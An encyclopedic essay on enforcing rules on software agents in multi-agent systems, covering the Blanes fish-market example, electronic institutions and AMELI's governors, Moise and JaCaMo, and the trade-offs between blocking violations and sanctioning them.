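# Run-time rule enforcement in agent societies: electronic institutions, Moise and JaCaMo

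## Why agent societies were given rules outside the agents

In run-time rule enforcement, software mediates between autonomous programs, called agents, and holds them to explicit rules while they run. It is a topic in multi-agent systems research, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents work, trade or compete in a common setting. Groups in Spain, France, Brazil and Italy built the main systems from the late 1990s onward. An electronic institution confines all interaction to a machine-readable set of roles, protocols and rules. Moise describes a group of agents as an organisation with roles, collective goals and duties. JaCaMo combines Moise with a programming language for agents and a shared environment in which they act.

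In this literature, an agent is a program that pursues goals and chooses its own actions. A program that bids in an auction with its owner's money is also an agent in the older legal sense, a person who acts for a principal under limited authority. A multi-agent system puts several agents in one setting, and it is open if agents from different authors may enter and leave at run time. Middleware is the layer of software between the agents and the network. Agents use it to send messages or register as participants, and it can check these requests as they pass through.

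### The vocabulary in an auction house

The fish auctions of Spanish harbours have been the field's standard example since it began, and Noriega describes one in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*. Every day the local fleet unloads its catch in a large building, where an auction house, the *lonja* (in Catalan *llotja*), sells it on the fishermen's behalf. The staff label each box with weight, variety and quality. An auctioneer starts at a fairly high price and lowers it rapidly until somebody says "mine". The buyer pays the house before taking the fish away, and the house keeps a commission and pays the fisherman.

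In an auction, buyer, seller and auctioneer are roles. Pablo Noriega's doctoral thesis, *Agent Mediated Auctions* (1997), defined a role as the set of rules of behaviour that an agent is supposed to follow, so the rules apply to whoever fills the role. An agent may buy at one moment and sell at another. *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) adds that all agents in a role should have the same rights, duties and opportunities, and that outside agents may never take a staff role such as auctioneer.

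A norm is an explicit rule about what an agent in a given role must do (an obligation), may do (a permission) or must not do (a prohibition). The auction house at Blanes, a Catalan port where Noriega did his fieldwork, had all three kinds. It required sellers to sort fish of different quality into different lots, allowed a winning bidder to take only some of the boxes in a lot and leave the rest for another round, and prohibited sellers from selling fish outside the house. Researchers call such rules deontic, after the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission.

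In an auction hall, a buyer who says "mine" is committed to pay. Electronic institutions generalise this with the illocution, a typed message that counts as an act, such as a bid, an offer or an acceptance. Arcos and colleagues assume that every interaction either is such a message or comes with one, and that nothing else changes the state the agents share. This assumption matters because middleware can check only what passes through it. If everything an agent does to the others takes the form of a message, the middleware can check all of it.

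### What the builders could not assume

Participants in a market have their own interests, so the auction house at the Blanes fish market could not rely on goodwill. A fisherman who passed off a mixed lot as top quality got a better price per kilo. One who sold privately avoided 14% value-added tax and the house's 2% commission, although Noriega observed that private deals also reduced the supply in the hall and shifted control to the buyers.

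Software traders have the same motives and are harder to assess. A buyer program connects over a network and may be written in any language, and the auction house cannot examine how it decides. Noriega wanted to enforce the market's conventions even on agents whose owners and workings were unknown. He wrote of such agents that "we cannot have any way of knowing what is inside them". His later paper assumes that participants can communicate, but nothing about their rationality, capabilities or intentions, and it allows that some may be unreliable or malevolent.

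The Barcelona researchers soon turned their electronic fish market into a test-bed for competing traders. *Trading Agents in Auction-based Tournaments* (Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2000) describes a contest whose buyer agents came from undergraduates at the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. The organisers set the market's rules but left the design of the agents entirely open. They planned for agents that bid more than their credit. The auctioneer would restart the round at a higher price, fine the agent, and expel it from the room unless it paid.

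Participants also had reason to distrust the auction house. In 1997 many people still hesitated to buy anything online, and Noriega quoted a G7 document that attributed this to the lack of a predictable legal environment. He proposed making the house accountable by stating the auction's rules explicitly enough for an independent auditor to check them. The auditor could certify that a given program obeys the rules, and could also establish that the house failed to apply them on a particular day. The program's owner could then, in principle, sue the house and win.

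*S-Moise+*, by Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, treats an organisation as a set of constraints that a group of agents adopts to limit their autonomy and reach common goals more easily. It is also meant for open systems, where nobody knows what kind of agent will enter. Its running example, though, is a football team, whose players may get in each other's way and have little reason to cheat one another. The Moise and market lines of work both allow for unknown agents, but only the market line focused on dishonest conduct from the beginning. This difference affects how much can be proved about hostile agents in a design from either line.

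### Rules inside the agent, rules around it

Hübner and colleagues call a rule's implementation endogenous if it builds the rule into the agents' own reasoning, and exogenous if a framework around the agents guarantees the rule whatever the agents are like.

At Blanes, a buyer with a credit line of 500,000 pesetas who has already spent 450,000 can spend only 50,000 more. If this limit is endogenous, every buyer program checks the price against the remaining balance and does not bid when the price is higher. In the exogenous version, the auction house keeps the balance, and a bid above it has no effect. The two markets behave identically as long as every buyer program contains a working check.

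If a single team writes all the agents, the endogenous version is sensible. *Organisation Oriented Programming of MAS*, a 2009 set of slides by Hübner, Kitio and colleagues on the Moise team, places several software-engineering methods of the period in this category, including Gaia and MaSE. In these methods, designers draw up an organisation on paper and programmers hard-code it into the agents, which have no knowledge of it as an organisation when they run. The approach fails in an open system because whoever runs the system would have to trust strangers' claims that their agents contain the rule. Every rule change would also require every owner to edit a program, and the rules would have to be written separately for each programming language used.

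When the infrastructure enforces the rules, an agent's architecture and programming language do not matter, so Hübner and colleagues judge this exogenous approach the better fit for open and mixed populations. Access to the rules will probably still help agents plan, but their compliance no longer depends on how well they understand the rules.

Noriega wrote that a rule in the protocol binds all agents uniformly and unavoidably and allows them to be simpler, but makes the system less flexible. He thought designers should be able to put rules in either the protocol or the agents. Hübner and colleagues described the same trade-off as one between organisations too loose to help and organisations so stiff that they extinguish the agents' autonomy.

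An institution's reach is also limited, because, as Arcos and colleagues point out, it disregards whatever happens outside it. They claim to handle only open systems whose members are "willing to conform to a common, explicit, set of interaction conventions". This is compatible with the premise that participants may be malevolent if an entrant only has to accept that all its dealings with the others will go through the institution's messages. Once it has accepted that, the design does not need it to be honest. An agent with some other way of reaching its counterparts falls outside the guarantee, like the fisherman who sells his catch from a van.

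### Blanes, and Douglass North's institutions

The fish-market project at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona began, in Noriega's words, as "a toy problem domain", with a hint of practical use. Auctions suited the purpose because a bidder only has to name a price or stay silent, while the reasoning behind the bid can be as elaborate as its author likes.

The auction house at Blanes had already automated its afternoon sessions. A display counted the price down, and each buyer pressed the single button on an infrared device instead of shouting "mine". Noriega could therefore compare rules applied by a machine with rules applied by people, in the same building and often in the same hour. When two buyers pressed at the same instant, the system declared a collision and offered the lot again at a price 20% higher. Buyers could not argue their way out of this rule, and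 auctioneers could not waive it for a friend. Noriega called such rules structurally enforced.

He called other rules discretionally enforced because they depended on staff or on the goodwill of buyers and sellers. When a buyer's credit ran out, his button stopped working. He could then call out for more credit in the middle of the round, and if the accounts staff knew nothing against him, the auctioneer granted it and auctioned the lot again by voice. To enforce the sorting of fish by quality, staff inspected every box on arrival, the auctioneer could split a suspicious lot, and buyers could return a lot if they had been tricked. A determined seller could still get past all these checks. The house had no mechanism of its own against private sales outside the hall and relied on the tax authorities.

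Noriega saw no point in removing human judgement merely because a machine could replace it. The discretion over credit let the house take a small risk for a good customer, which served the buyer, the seller and the house. He thought trust kept people coming to Blanes, and that it came from a mixture of fixed rules and sensible exceptions. Much of the later argument about whether to block violations or punish them goes back to this mixture.

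The theory came from economics. Noriega thanks a friend for directing him to the work of the economic historian Douglass North when he was "re-inventing the wheel". North understood institutions as the rules of the game, constraints on how people deal with one another. The Barcelona group adopted the idea almost unchanged, and Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar describe an institution as a "set of artificial constraints that articulate agent interactions". The idea appealed to software designers because it separates the rules from the players and from the firm that upholds them, although in everyday speech people call the auction house itself an institution. Noriega (2006) compared an institution to a neatly fenced plot in an open field. Outside, things may be confused and unpredictable, while inside the agents play on level ground. If the rules are separate, somebody can write them down, inspect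 them and run them as a program without knowing who will take part.

Noriega proposed that software should uphold for agents the same conditions that the *llotja* upheld for people. These covered how goods were presented and delivered, who could take part, how participants behaved on the premises, and whether they kept their public commitments. He also generalised the button, which let a buyer take the one action the rules allowed, into a component called the governor. The governor would stand between each agent and the institution and filter messages in both directions.

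A program can enforce some conventions of the *llotja* better than others. It can refuse a late bid with certainty, for example, but it cannot inspect the fish. In his later paper, Noriega sorts the conventions of an auction house into those that regulate interaction, those that tie the institution's terms to the physical world (the label on the box has to match the fish in it), and those that give its outcomes force outside the institution, such as the legal transfer of ownership. The framework his group had built by then handled a large class of the interaction conventions rather well. It treated the link to the physical world only in a simple way, and it implemented only those conventions of the third kind that are inherent in running the institution on a computer.

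### From one fish market to general platforms

The first Fishmarket programs ran a single kind of market. Later systems separated the platform from the rules, so a designer could write a specification and have general software apply it.

In 2002 Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier presented Moise+, a model for describing an organisation by its roles and groups, its collective goals, and the permissions and obligations that connect them. The Barcelona group followed in 2004 with AMELI, a platform that runs any electronic institution specified for it and enforces the institution's conventions on the participants. S-Moise+, open-source middleware from 2005, did a similar job for organisations described in Moise+. Between about 2008 and 2010 the Moise researchers, with colleagues in Bologna, moved the management of the organisation into artifacts, which are shared objects that agents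 can observe and operate. According to the MOISE documentation, they programmed these artifacts first in Java and later in a special language for norms. JaCaMo, developed between 2011 and 2013, combined the artifacts with the agent language Jason and the environment platform CArtAgO.

Other groups were developing similar frameworks at the same time. Hübner and colleagues name MadKit, which is based on a model of agents, groups and roles, and KARMA, which is based on a model of teamwork.

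## Blocking violations and punishing them

At Blanes, a buyer's button stopped working when the buyer ran out of credit, but a seller could mix poor fish with good and hope the inspectors missed it. The credit rule is an example of regimentation, which makes agents unable to violate a constraint, while the rule against mixing fish is an example of regulation, which leaves them able to violate it and tries to ensure that they choose not to. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit this distinction to a 1993 paper on law and computer systems by the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot. Regulation usually works by sanctioning: the system lets a violation happen, detects it and attaches a consequence. Some authors use "enforcement" only for sanctioning, but it is also the general term for making norms effective by either method.

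Jones and Sergot (1995), in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, took the library regulations at Imperial College London as their example and argued that a logic of duty becomes necessary once somebody has to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. A library needs that distinction because borrowers keep books too long. If nobody could break a rule, what it requires would always happen, and there would be no difference to describe.

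*Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, 2008) precisely defines regimentation, which blocks violations, and sanctioning, which punishes them, in a small programming language. The system holds a list of facts about a shared environment, for example that a passenger is on the platform and has no ticket. When an agent attempts an action, the interpreter works out the resulting state and applies the norms to it. If that state contains a violation that the programmer has marked as impossible, the interpreter blocks the action. If it contains an ordinary violation, the interpreter allows the action and adds the sanction to the new state. In the paper's example, a passenger who walks onto the platform without a ticket is fined 10 euros, and a passenger who tries to board the train without one is blocked. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes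 regimentation as making some of the system's possible paths inaccessible, while sanctioning only discourages agents from taking them.

An automated auction can block a forbidden bid by disabling its transmission or by changing the definition of a valid bid so that the forbidden one has no effect, as Artikis, Sergot and Pitt note in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*. They point out that anyone can bang a table with a mallet, but this closes the meeting only if the person has the institutional power to close it. Other bidders may still hear a void bid even though it doesn't change the price, so a rule meant to stop bidders from signalling to one another would need to block transmission.

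### What blocking requires

The Utrecht language guarantees that blocked violations never occur, but the guarantee depends on the assumption that the system observes every external action. In that language, the program that checks an action also determines its effect. In less controlled settings, regimentation removes violations only if four conditions hold. Every relevant act must pass through the enforcer, meaning the software or person that applies the rule. The enforcer must be able to decide from the information it has at that moment. The violation must be an act, since an enforcer cannot block a failure to act. Finally, the rule's author must have foreseen the case, or the software will block things that nobody wanted to prevent.

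| Case | Passes through the enforcer? | Decidable at that moment? | An act? | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bid above the buyer's credit | Yes, if the house takes bids only through its own system | Yes, if the house keeps the balance | Yes | Usually |
| A buyer who never pays | Only if the house also handles the money | Not before the deadline | No | Yes |
| A paper over a conference's page limit | Yes, at the submission site | The page count is, a dispute over what belongs in it may not be | Yes | Usually |
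| Speeding in an emergency | Only with a limiter in every car | The speed is, the reason is not | Yes | No |

The excessive bid is the easiest of these to block. Noriega and colleagues explain why with a similar example: a bank's computers can ensure that an account never goes into overdraft, but they cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than he has. A system can regiment only what it manipulates, and can only regulate the rest. For the same reason, an auction house can hold a buyer to the credit it granted, but not to a private limit that the owner gave the buyer program.

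A filter can block an action but not an omission, such as a failure to pay. A designer can still block whatever the defaulter wants to do next. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, give the example of web shops that deliver only after the customer has agreed to a credit card charge. Similarly, buyers at Blanes must pay before taking the fish away. Both rules depend on the enforcer holding something the other party still wants. A library has already handed over the book, and Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, use the duty to return it within two weeks as their example of a norm that designers cannot regiment.

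Making one step wait for another also causes delay and inconvenience. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum imagine a postal service whose courier waits while the addressee opens each parcel and confirms that the contents are intact. Nobody would accept a damaged parcel, but delivery would be slow and everybody would have to stay at home for it. Dastani and colleagues likewise left the platform in their station open because checking each passenger at the entrance would create queues.

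A submission site can count a file's pages and reject it if it is too long, but the site may be unable to decide at upload whether an appendix counts. For norms whose violation can be detected only after the act, *The Norm Implementation Problem* proposes "retarded preconditions", where the system permits the act, checks the condition later and undoes the act if the condition fails. The paper's example is a ban on throwing a six. A simple block would have to forbid throwing the die at all, whereas with roll-back the player throws and the system cancels any six. A conference could likewise accept an upload and withdraw it after a closer look. Roll-back works for database entries and submissions, but not for acts that cannot be undone, such as eating a fish.

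Regimentation causes problems when a rule's author fails to foresee an exception. *Governing Governance* (2017) objects that regimentation assumes hard constraints are available and makes no allowance for exceptional circumstances, such as a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. The rule's author could add an exception for emergencies, but the car's speed limiter would then have to establish within seconds whether the emergency was real. With sanctions, this can be decided later. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule that fines an agent for missing a deadline unless the system has a record that the agent was in an emergency. Even if nobody thought to write such an exception, the driver can reach the hospital and contest the fine afterwards.

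### What punishment requires

A system must detect a violation before it can punish it, so Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum split enforcement into checks and reactions, each with its own norms. In an example based on the Spanish organ transplant service, the main norm forbids using racial data to allocate organs, a check norm requires random inspections every two months, and a reaction norm fines the hospital. Checks may also be continuous, like a referee's, or start from a complaint, which the institution needs something like a tribunal to test. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) has norms that apply to any agent that caused a violation and metanorms that apply to every agent that saw it.

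The sanction must also reach the right party, and that party must not be able to return easily under a new name. Noriega and colleagues list managing participants' access and identity as a task of the organisation behind a regulated system. They add that a trading program normally represents a person or firm, its principal, who has to bear the consequences of what the program does. If a program has no identifiable principal, the institution can collect a fine only from money the program has deposited with it.

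Finally, the penalty has to affect something the agent pursues. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum see two sorts of sanction that make sense for software. The institution can restrict what the agent does next, by a ban or a fine that reduces its budget, or it can act on the agent's behalf, for instance by lowering its reputation or paying its bills from a deposit. They see no useful electronic equivalent of prison. Probation would not work either, because most agents would not take it as a warning.

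How well a sanction works depends on the agent's design. Blocking an action easily stops an agent that only reacts to its surroundings or plans toward fixed goals, but only the developer learns from this. An agent that can choose among goals may find another route. One that reasons about norms has probably weighed the fine before breaking the rule. Mild sanctions may be enough for an agent programmed to prefer compliance, but an open institution cannot verify that preference. This is the weakest point of sanctioning in an open system. External rules were appealing because nobody had to know how the agents worked, but choosing an effective deterrent requires guessing how they work.

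The same examples meet these requirements to different degrees. Sanctions suit a page limit well, since any reviewer can count the pages, the authors' names are on the submission form, and rejection denies them the publication they wanted. Sanctions work less well against the buyer who never pays. His default is easy to detect from a clock and a bank statement, but he already has the goods and may not care about a ban. An auction house can see an excessive bid at once, but if it can fine the bidder, it could usually have refused the bid. The fine does not deter the driver on the way to hospital, which is the desired result.

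Somebody also has to carry out the punishment. In the program that Yan and colleagues use as an illustration, an agent called bob has two seconds to apply a fine to another agent, and the system removes him if he does not. The general pattern, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, is a recursive definition:

Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

S is the set of norms to implement, and Regiment(S) is the part that the designer makes unbreakable. For the remaining norms, Enforce adds check and reaction norms, which must also be implemented. The process ends only when the system regiments a whole level of norms or ignores violations at that level. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum thought one level of punishment was enough in software, because the institution's designer also programs the referee and can make it flawless. They conceded that this would no longer hold if institutions hired outside agents as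 enforcers. Sanctioning in these designs therefore depends on regimentation one level up, which makes the fine unavoidable.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

In a made-up example, a seller program gains 200 euros by passing off a mixed lot of fish as top quality. Inspectors detect one such lot in four and the fine is 500 euros, but the seller keeps its gain even when caught. The expected fine is 0.25 × 500 = 125 euros, so cheating earns the seller 75 euros per lot on average, and a program that maximises its average return will cheat.

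Cheating pays whenever G > p × F, where G is the gain, p the probability of detection and F the fine. The house can prevent it by raising the fine above 200 / 0.25 = 800 euros, or by keeping the fine at 500 euros and detecting more than two in five fraudulent lots. It could also make the seller refund the buyer whenever it detects the fraud. Cheating would then bring in 200 euros only in the three cases out of four that go undetected, or 150 on average, and any fine above 600 euros would deter it. The refund also compensates the victim, which Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum treat as a separate purpose of sanctions.

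If the seller has left a deposit of 300 euros and can abandon its account and register again for free, it can lose at most 300 euros, whatever the official fine. At the same detection rate, its expected loss is 75 euros and its expected gain from cheating is 125 euros. The house would have to detect more than two in three violations for honesty to pay better. Where new identities are cheap, the fines an institution can collect are limited, and an institution that cannot raise that limit has to spend more on inspection or go back to blocking.

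The sum assumes that the seller knows the detection rate and is indifferent to risk. It also seems to imply that fines should be very large, since they cost less than inspectors. *The Norm Implementation Problem* warns against very large fines because an agent already facing the maximum has no reason to refrain from further violations. Large fines may also drive away honest traders. If the fine for late delivery is 1,000 euros, a supplier that delivers late through bad luck in 2% of its contracts loses an average of 20 euros per contract. If it earns only 15 euros per contract before fines, it will stop signing contracts.

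### Penalties in contracts

Henrique Lopes Cardoso and Eugénio Oliveira, at the University of Porto, designed an electronic institution for business contracts in which agents may break the rules. In *Institutional Reality and Norms* (2006), they rejected infrastructure that lets an agent choose only between following a fixed protocol and doing nothing. They designed for firms that form a temporary consortium, possibly without ever having worked together. Firms new to each other have no record on which to base trust, so they rely on a third party to verify that each keeps its promises.

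In this institution, a contract is a set of norms that the parties add while the system is running. Each norm has a context (the contract it belongs to), a situation in which it applies, and a prescription. For example, a sales contract might require the buyer to pay by a certain date once the goods have arrived. The institution also has general norms, including policies for handling violations, and default clauses that fill gaps in contracts.

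Agents may send one another any messages, but the institution records only those addressed to it. It therefore relies on other agents to report payments and deliveries. Agents in a banking role certify transfers of money, delivery trackers certify the arrival of goods, and messengers certify the exchange of information. An institutional clock generates events as time passes, so the system can detect a missed deadline even when the defaulter has sent nothing. The institution can then detect a buyer who never pays, provided that the bank is reliable and the parties route the payment through it.

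In *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, Lopes Cardoso (2010) let the party owed an obligation help monitor it. His model also adapts the size of its deterrent sanctions, aiming for compliance without discouraging too many agents from signing contracts. He tested the model in a simulation where agents differed in risk tolerance and social awareness, and more socially concerned populations tended to need fewer deterrent sanctions. He presented this as an initial exploration that agreed with real-life experience. Because the agents were simulated, the result supports the model's logic but gives little evidence of how large a fine would hold actual firms to their contracts.

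### Whether agents should be able to break the rules

Many of these researchers thought that agents ought to be able to violate norms, partly for a conceptual reason. Noriega and colleagues write that a constraint nobody can violate is more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, than a norm. This is a reason not to call such a constraint a norm, but it doesn't show whether a designer should use one.

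The practical argument concerns what agents lose when violations are blocked. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum compare three ways of organising a game of chess. A chess program accepts only legal moves. With a flawless referee, a player can make an illegal move on purpose, perhaps to distract the opponent, and take the penalty. In a live contest with a human referee, violations may go unnoticed, so a player who never cheats can earn the opponent's trust. Distraction is a doubtful benefit, since it harms the opponent. The point about trust is stronger, because a clean record is informative only if the agent could have cheated. Grossi and his colleagues also suggest that a tournament could use such a record to decide whom to admit.

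*The Norm Implementation Problem* observes that policy makers often favour regimentation because agents make mistakes, but that policy makers also have limited foresight and legislate under uncertainty. It concludes that most people therefore prefer sanctions, at least where the legal system is reliable. The builders of electronic institutions accepted some of this criticism. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007), co-written by Noriega and others from Barcelona, acknowledged that existing implementations mostly constrained behaviour and so severely limited the agents' autonomy.

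The argument for blocking is that some violations do too much harm to allow. A fine is an adequate remedy only if the violator can pay and money can repair the harm, and neither is certain when a stranger's program empties an account and disappears. Blocking also gives the other participants a guarantee they can rely on when they plan. It restricts only what an agent does to others, so the agent's owner can still give it any goals and any reasoning.

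Both sides can accept a mixture of blocking and punishment. In their program, Dastani and colleagues block agents from boarding without a ticket but fine them for standing on the platform without one, which they regard as less serious. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum expected most institutions to regiment a few norms and sanction breaches of the others. When a norm is regimented, a person with authority to make exceptions can reduce the harm of a wrong refusal, as the accounts staff did at Blanes. AMELI, the Barcelona group's platform, was the purest example of blocking. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum judged it clear and well protected but slow to adapt, because its designers had to know every possible move in advance.

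## Electronic institutions and the AMELI governors

AMELI takes its list of possible moves from a specification that a designer creates before any agent connects. The designer uses ISLANDER, a graphical editor that exports the institution as an XML file, which AMELI loads and runs. The designer can change the rules by loading a new file, without changing AMELI's code. In *AMELI* (2004), Esteva, Rosell and colleagues explained the platform with a double auction, a market in which buyers submit demands and sellers submit offers. Traders first tell a trade manager what they want to buy or sell. Once enough of them are interested in the same commodity, the trade manager opens an auction for it.

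Traders in this market act on one another only through illocutions. Arcos and colleagues write an illocution as

ι(speaker, hearer, φ, t)

where ι is a particle such as "declare", "request" or "promise", φ is the content of the message and t is the time. Before drawing any conversation, the designer lists the particles, the vocabulary for φ and the roles. Staff such as the trade manager take internal roles, and visitors take external ones. The designer can also declare relations between roles, for instance that nobody may hold two particular roles at once, or that one role has authority over another.

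### Scenes as graphs

A scene is one regulated group conversation. The double-auction market has two main scenes, a meeting room where the trade manager matches traders interested in the same commodity and a trade room where the matched traders hold the auction. The designer draws each scene as a graph whose nodes are the states of the conversation and whose arcs are the permitted transitions between them.

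Each arc has either a timeout or an illocution scheme, which is a message with blanks, such as "buyer x demands q units at p euros". When an agent sends a message that fits the scheme, its values fill the blanks, and AMELI stores them as the context of the conversation. An arc can also have constraints that refer to these stored values. For example, once agents have made all the bids and offers of a round, a constraint can let buyers accept only the lowest offer.

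The graph defines both permissions and prohibitions. In any state, agents may send the messages on the outgoing arcs, and no other message has any effect. The designer therefore never has to write a prohibition, but a useful message the designer forgot to include is blocked along with fraudulent ones.

Esteva and colleagues define a scene formally as a list of eleven elements:

s = ⟨R, CL, W, w₀, W_f, (WA_r), (WE_r), Θ, λ, min, Max⟩

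*Model Checking Electronic Institutions* (Huget, Esteva and colleagues, 2002) prints the complete code of a small scene in which buyers ask for admission to a fish auction. The code gives a value for every element of the scene.

| Element | Meaning | In the buyer-admission scene |
|---|---|---|
| R | The roles that take part | Buyer admitter, buyer |
| CL | The language of the messages | Request, accept, deny, inform |
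| W | The states | W0, W1, W2, W3, W4 |
| w₀ | The initial state | W0 |
| W_f | The final states | W4 |
| WA_r | For each role, the states in which it may enter | Admitter: W0. Buyer: W0, W2, W3 |
| WE_r | For each role, the states in which it may leave | Admitter: W4. Buyer: W2, W3, W4 |
| Θ | The arcs between states | Seven, among them W0 to W1 |
| λ | The label on each arc | On W0 to W1, a buyer's request with login and password |
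| min, Max | The fewest and the most agents in each role | One admitter, several buyers |

A buyer's request moves the scene from W0 to W1. The admitter either accepts it, leading to W2, or denies it with a reason, leading to W3. From W2 or W3, another buyer request returns the scene to W1. When the auction closes, the admitter informs everybody and the scene ends in W4.

Entry and exit states keep agents from joining or leaving in the middle of an exchange. In this scene, buyers can join or leave whenever no request is waiting for an answer. Every role must have at least one exit state. The limits per role matter most at the start, because a scene cannot begin until each role has its minimum number of agents.

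### The network of scenes, and the norms

The designer then joins the scenes into a network, which the Barcelona group calls the performative structure. The double-auction market has an entrance scene, the meeting room, the trade room and an exit scene. Agents move between scenes through transitions, and each arc into or out of a transition specifies which roles may use it. An agent leaves the meeting room as a trader and enters the trade room as a buyer or a seller.

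One scene definition can serve several conversations at once. The market runs a single meeting room but opens a new trade room for each group of traders that the trade manager matches. The designer decides whether an arriving agent joins one, some or all of a scene's running executions, or starts a new one. There are two kinds of transition between scenes. An "or" transition lets agents choose among the next scenes, and an "and" transition makes them wait for one another and then sends them into several scenes in parallel.

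A scene's graph can say what a buyer may do next, but some duties arise in one scene and fall due in another. The designer writes these as norms. In a simplified version with one term of each kind, a norm has the form

done(s₁, γ₁) ∧ e ∧ ¬done(s₂, γ₂) → obl

In words, if an agent has sent a message of type γ₁ in scene s₁, the message's values satisfy condition e, and nobody has yet sent a message of type γ₂ in scene s₂, then the obligation obl holds. In the double auction, a buyer who has accepted an offer but not yet paid is obliged to pay.

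The right-hand side of a norm can contain only obligations, so the norm itself cannot include a penalty. A designer who wants one has to add it through further norms and scenes.

### Managers and governors

While an institution runs, AMELI keeps a record of it, which Esteva and colleagues call the execution state:

Ω = ⟨Ag, Σ, T, Obl⟩

Ag is the set of agents present. Σ is the set of scene executions, and for each one AMELI stores the current state, the participants and their roles, and the values from all messages so far. T records the agents waiting in transitions and the scenes they have asked to join. Obl lists the pending obligations, each with an agent, the message it must send and the scene in which it must send it.

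Esteva and colleagues show the monitoring screen for one run of the market. Meeting room 5 was in state W1. In trade room 34, a trade manager, two buyers and two sellers had finished their auction. In trade room 50, a trade manager was still waiting alone for buyers and sellers.

AMELI consists of four kinds of agent. One institution manager starts the institution, admits agents and creates new scene executions. Each transition has a transition manager, which routes agents to their next scenes. Each scene execution has a scene manager, which is needed only until the scene finishes. Each visiting agent has its own governor, which handles all its dealings with the institution.

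Visitors cannot access the managers. Each visitor can open a channel only to its own governor, through a network socket or Java events, so agents can be written in any language that supports one of these channels. An agent can make nine kinds of request, including requests to enter, to say something in a scene, to move between scenes, and to get information such as who else is in the scene and which obligations the agent has. The governor also notifies the agent of messages from others, timeouts and new obligations.

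### An accepted bid and a refused one

Suppose BIGWire, a buyer in trade room 34, demands 10 units at 18 euros, which the rules allow.

1. BIGWire sends its governor a request to utter the demand, with a number that identifies the conversation.
2. The governor replies "agree", which means that the message is correct in itself. The reply to an incorrect message is "refuse", and to an unintelligible one "unknown".
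3. The governor forwards the demand to the scene manager.
4. The scene manager compares the demand with the arcs that leave the current state. It finds one whose scheme fits and checks that arc's constraints.
5. The scene manager moves the scene to its next state, stores the values and sends the demand to the governors of the addressees.
6. Those governors pass it on to their agents.
7. BIGWire's governor reports "success".

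In the run that Esteva and colleagues show, BIGWire demanded 0 units at 18 euros. The message was properly formed, so it reached the scene manager, which rejected it for breaking one of the constraints in step 4. BIGWire's governor then notified BIGWire that the action had failed. Such notices include the reason. The other traders never receive a rejected demand, and the auction stays in the same state, so the buyer can try again with a valid quantity.

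The AMELI paper describes step 4 only briefly. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) defines it exactly in Z, a mathematical notation for specifying software. The infrastructure collects the message patterns on all arcs leaving the current state, fills in every value the conversation has already fixed, and compares the results with the agent's message. If exactly one pattern fits, the infrastructure adds the new values to the history and tests the constraints. The scene moves on if they hold; otherwise, the infrastructure restores the old history and returns an error.

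In their example, an auctioneer is selling cod by falling price and has reached 10 euros. After the infrastructure has filled in the known values, the pattern allows any bidder to bid exactly 10 euros for cod. A bidder called JohnDoe does so, and his name fills the one remaining blank. If his credit is larger than 10 euros, as the arc's constraint requires, the bid counts and the infrastructure immediately reduces his credit by 10 euros. The arc expresses the credit rule from Blanes as a test and an update.

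A scene can also change state without a message. When it reaches a state with a timeout on an outgoing arc, the scene manager starts a countdown. If no valid message arrives in time, the scene follows that arc. Invalid messages do not stop the countdown, so an agent cannot use them to delay a round.

### Where the check takes place

In the 2004 design, the governor passes messages on and the scene manager decides whether they are valid. *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions* (Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu, 2010) instead describes a governor that keeps its own copy of the institution's state, applies the rules to everything its agent utters, and forwards only what complies. In the 2012 account, the scene manager again processes the utterances. The descriptions differ on which component stops BIGWire's demand for 0 units, but in all of them AMELI blocks it.

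Whether the governors or the scene manager filter messages affects load and timing. If the governors do it, a badly written buyer program that sends hundreds of invalid bids occupies only its own governor. If the scene manager does it, those bids can delay everyone else's. But a governor's copy of the state can be out of date. If two buyers accept the same last offer at almost the same instant, each governor could find the acceptance valid because its copy doesn't yet show the other buyer's message, and something would still have to choose between them. A single scene manager handles the two messages one at a time and rejects the second.

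### How an obligation begins and ends

Governors also keep track of their agents' obligations. Each governor runs JESS, a rule engine written in Java, which stores facts and carries out any rule whose conditions match them. The facts are the messages the governor's agent has sent and received.

AMELI splits every norm in the specification into two rules. The activation rule waits for the event that creates the duty, and the fulfilment rule waits for the event that discharges it. For the duty to pay in the double auction, they amount to this:

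- Activation: if the buyer has accepted an offer of q units at p euros from a seller, add the obligation to pay that seller q × p euros, and add a fulfilment rule for this debt.
- Fulfilment: if the buyer has paid that seller q × p euros, remove the obligation, and remove this rule.

A governor starts with only activation rules. Suppose BIGWire accepts an offer of 10 units at 18 euros. The governor's engine records an obligation to pay 180 euros and creates a fulfilment rule containing that amount and the seller's name. If BIGWire pays 100 euros, or pays the wrong seller, the rule does not match and the obligation remains. When BIGWire pays the right seller 180 euros, the engine deletes the obligation and the rule. The governor notifies BIGWire when the obligation arises and when it ends.

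If BIGWire never pays, the fulfilment rule never fires and the obligation stays on the list. Neither rule covers non-payment. AMELI therefore regiments what agents say but only records their obligations.

### What the guarantee covers

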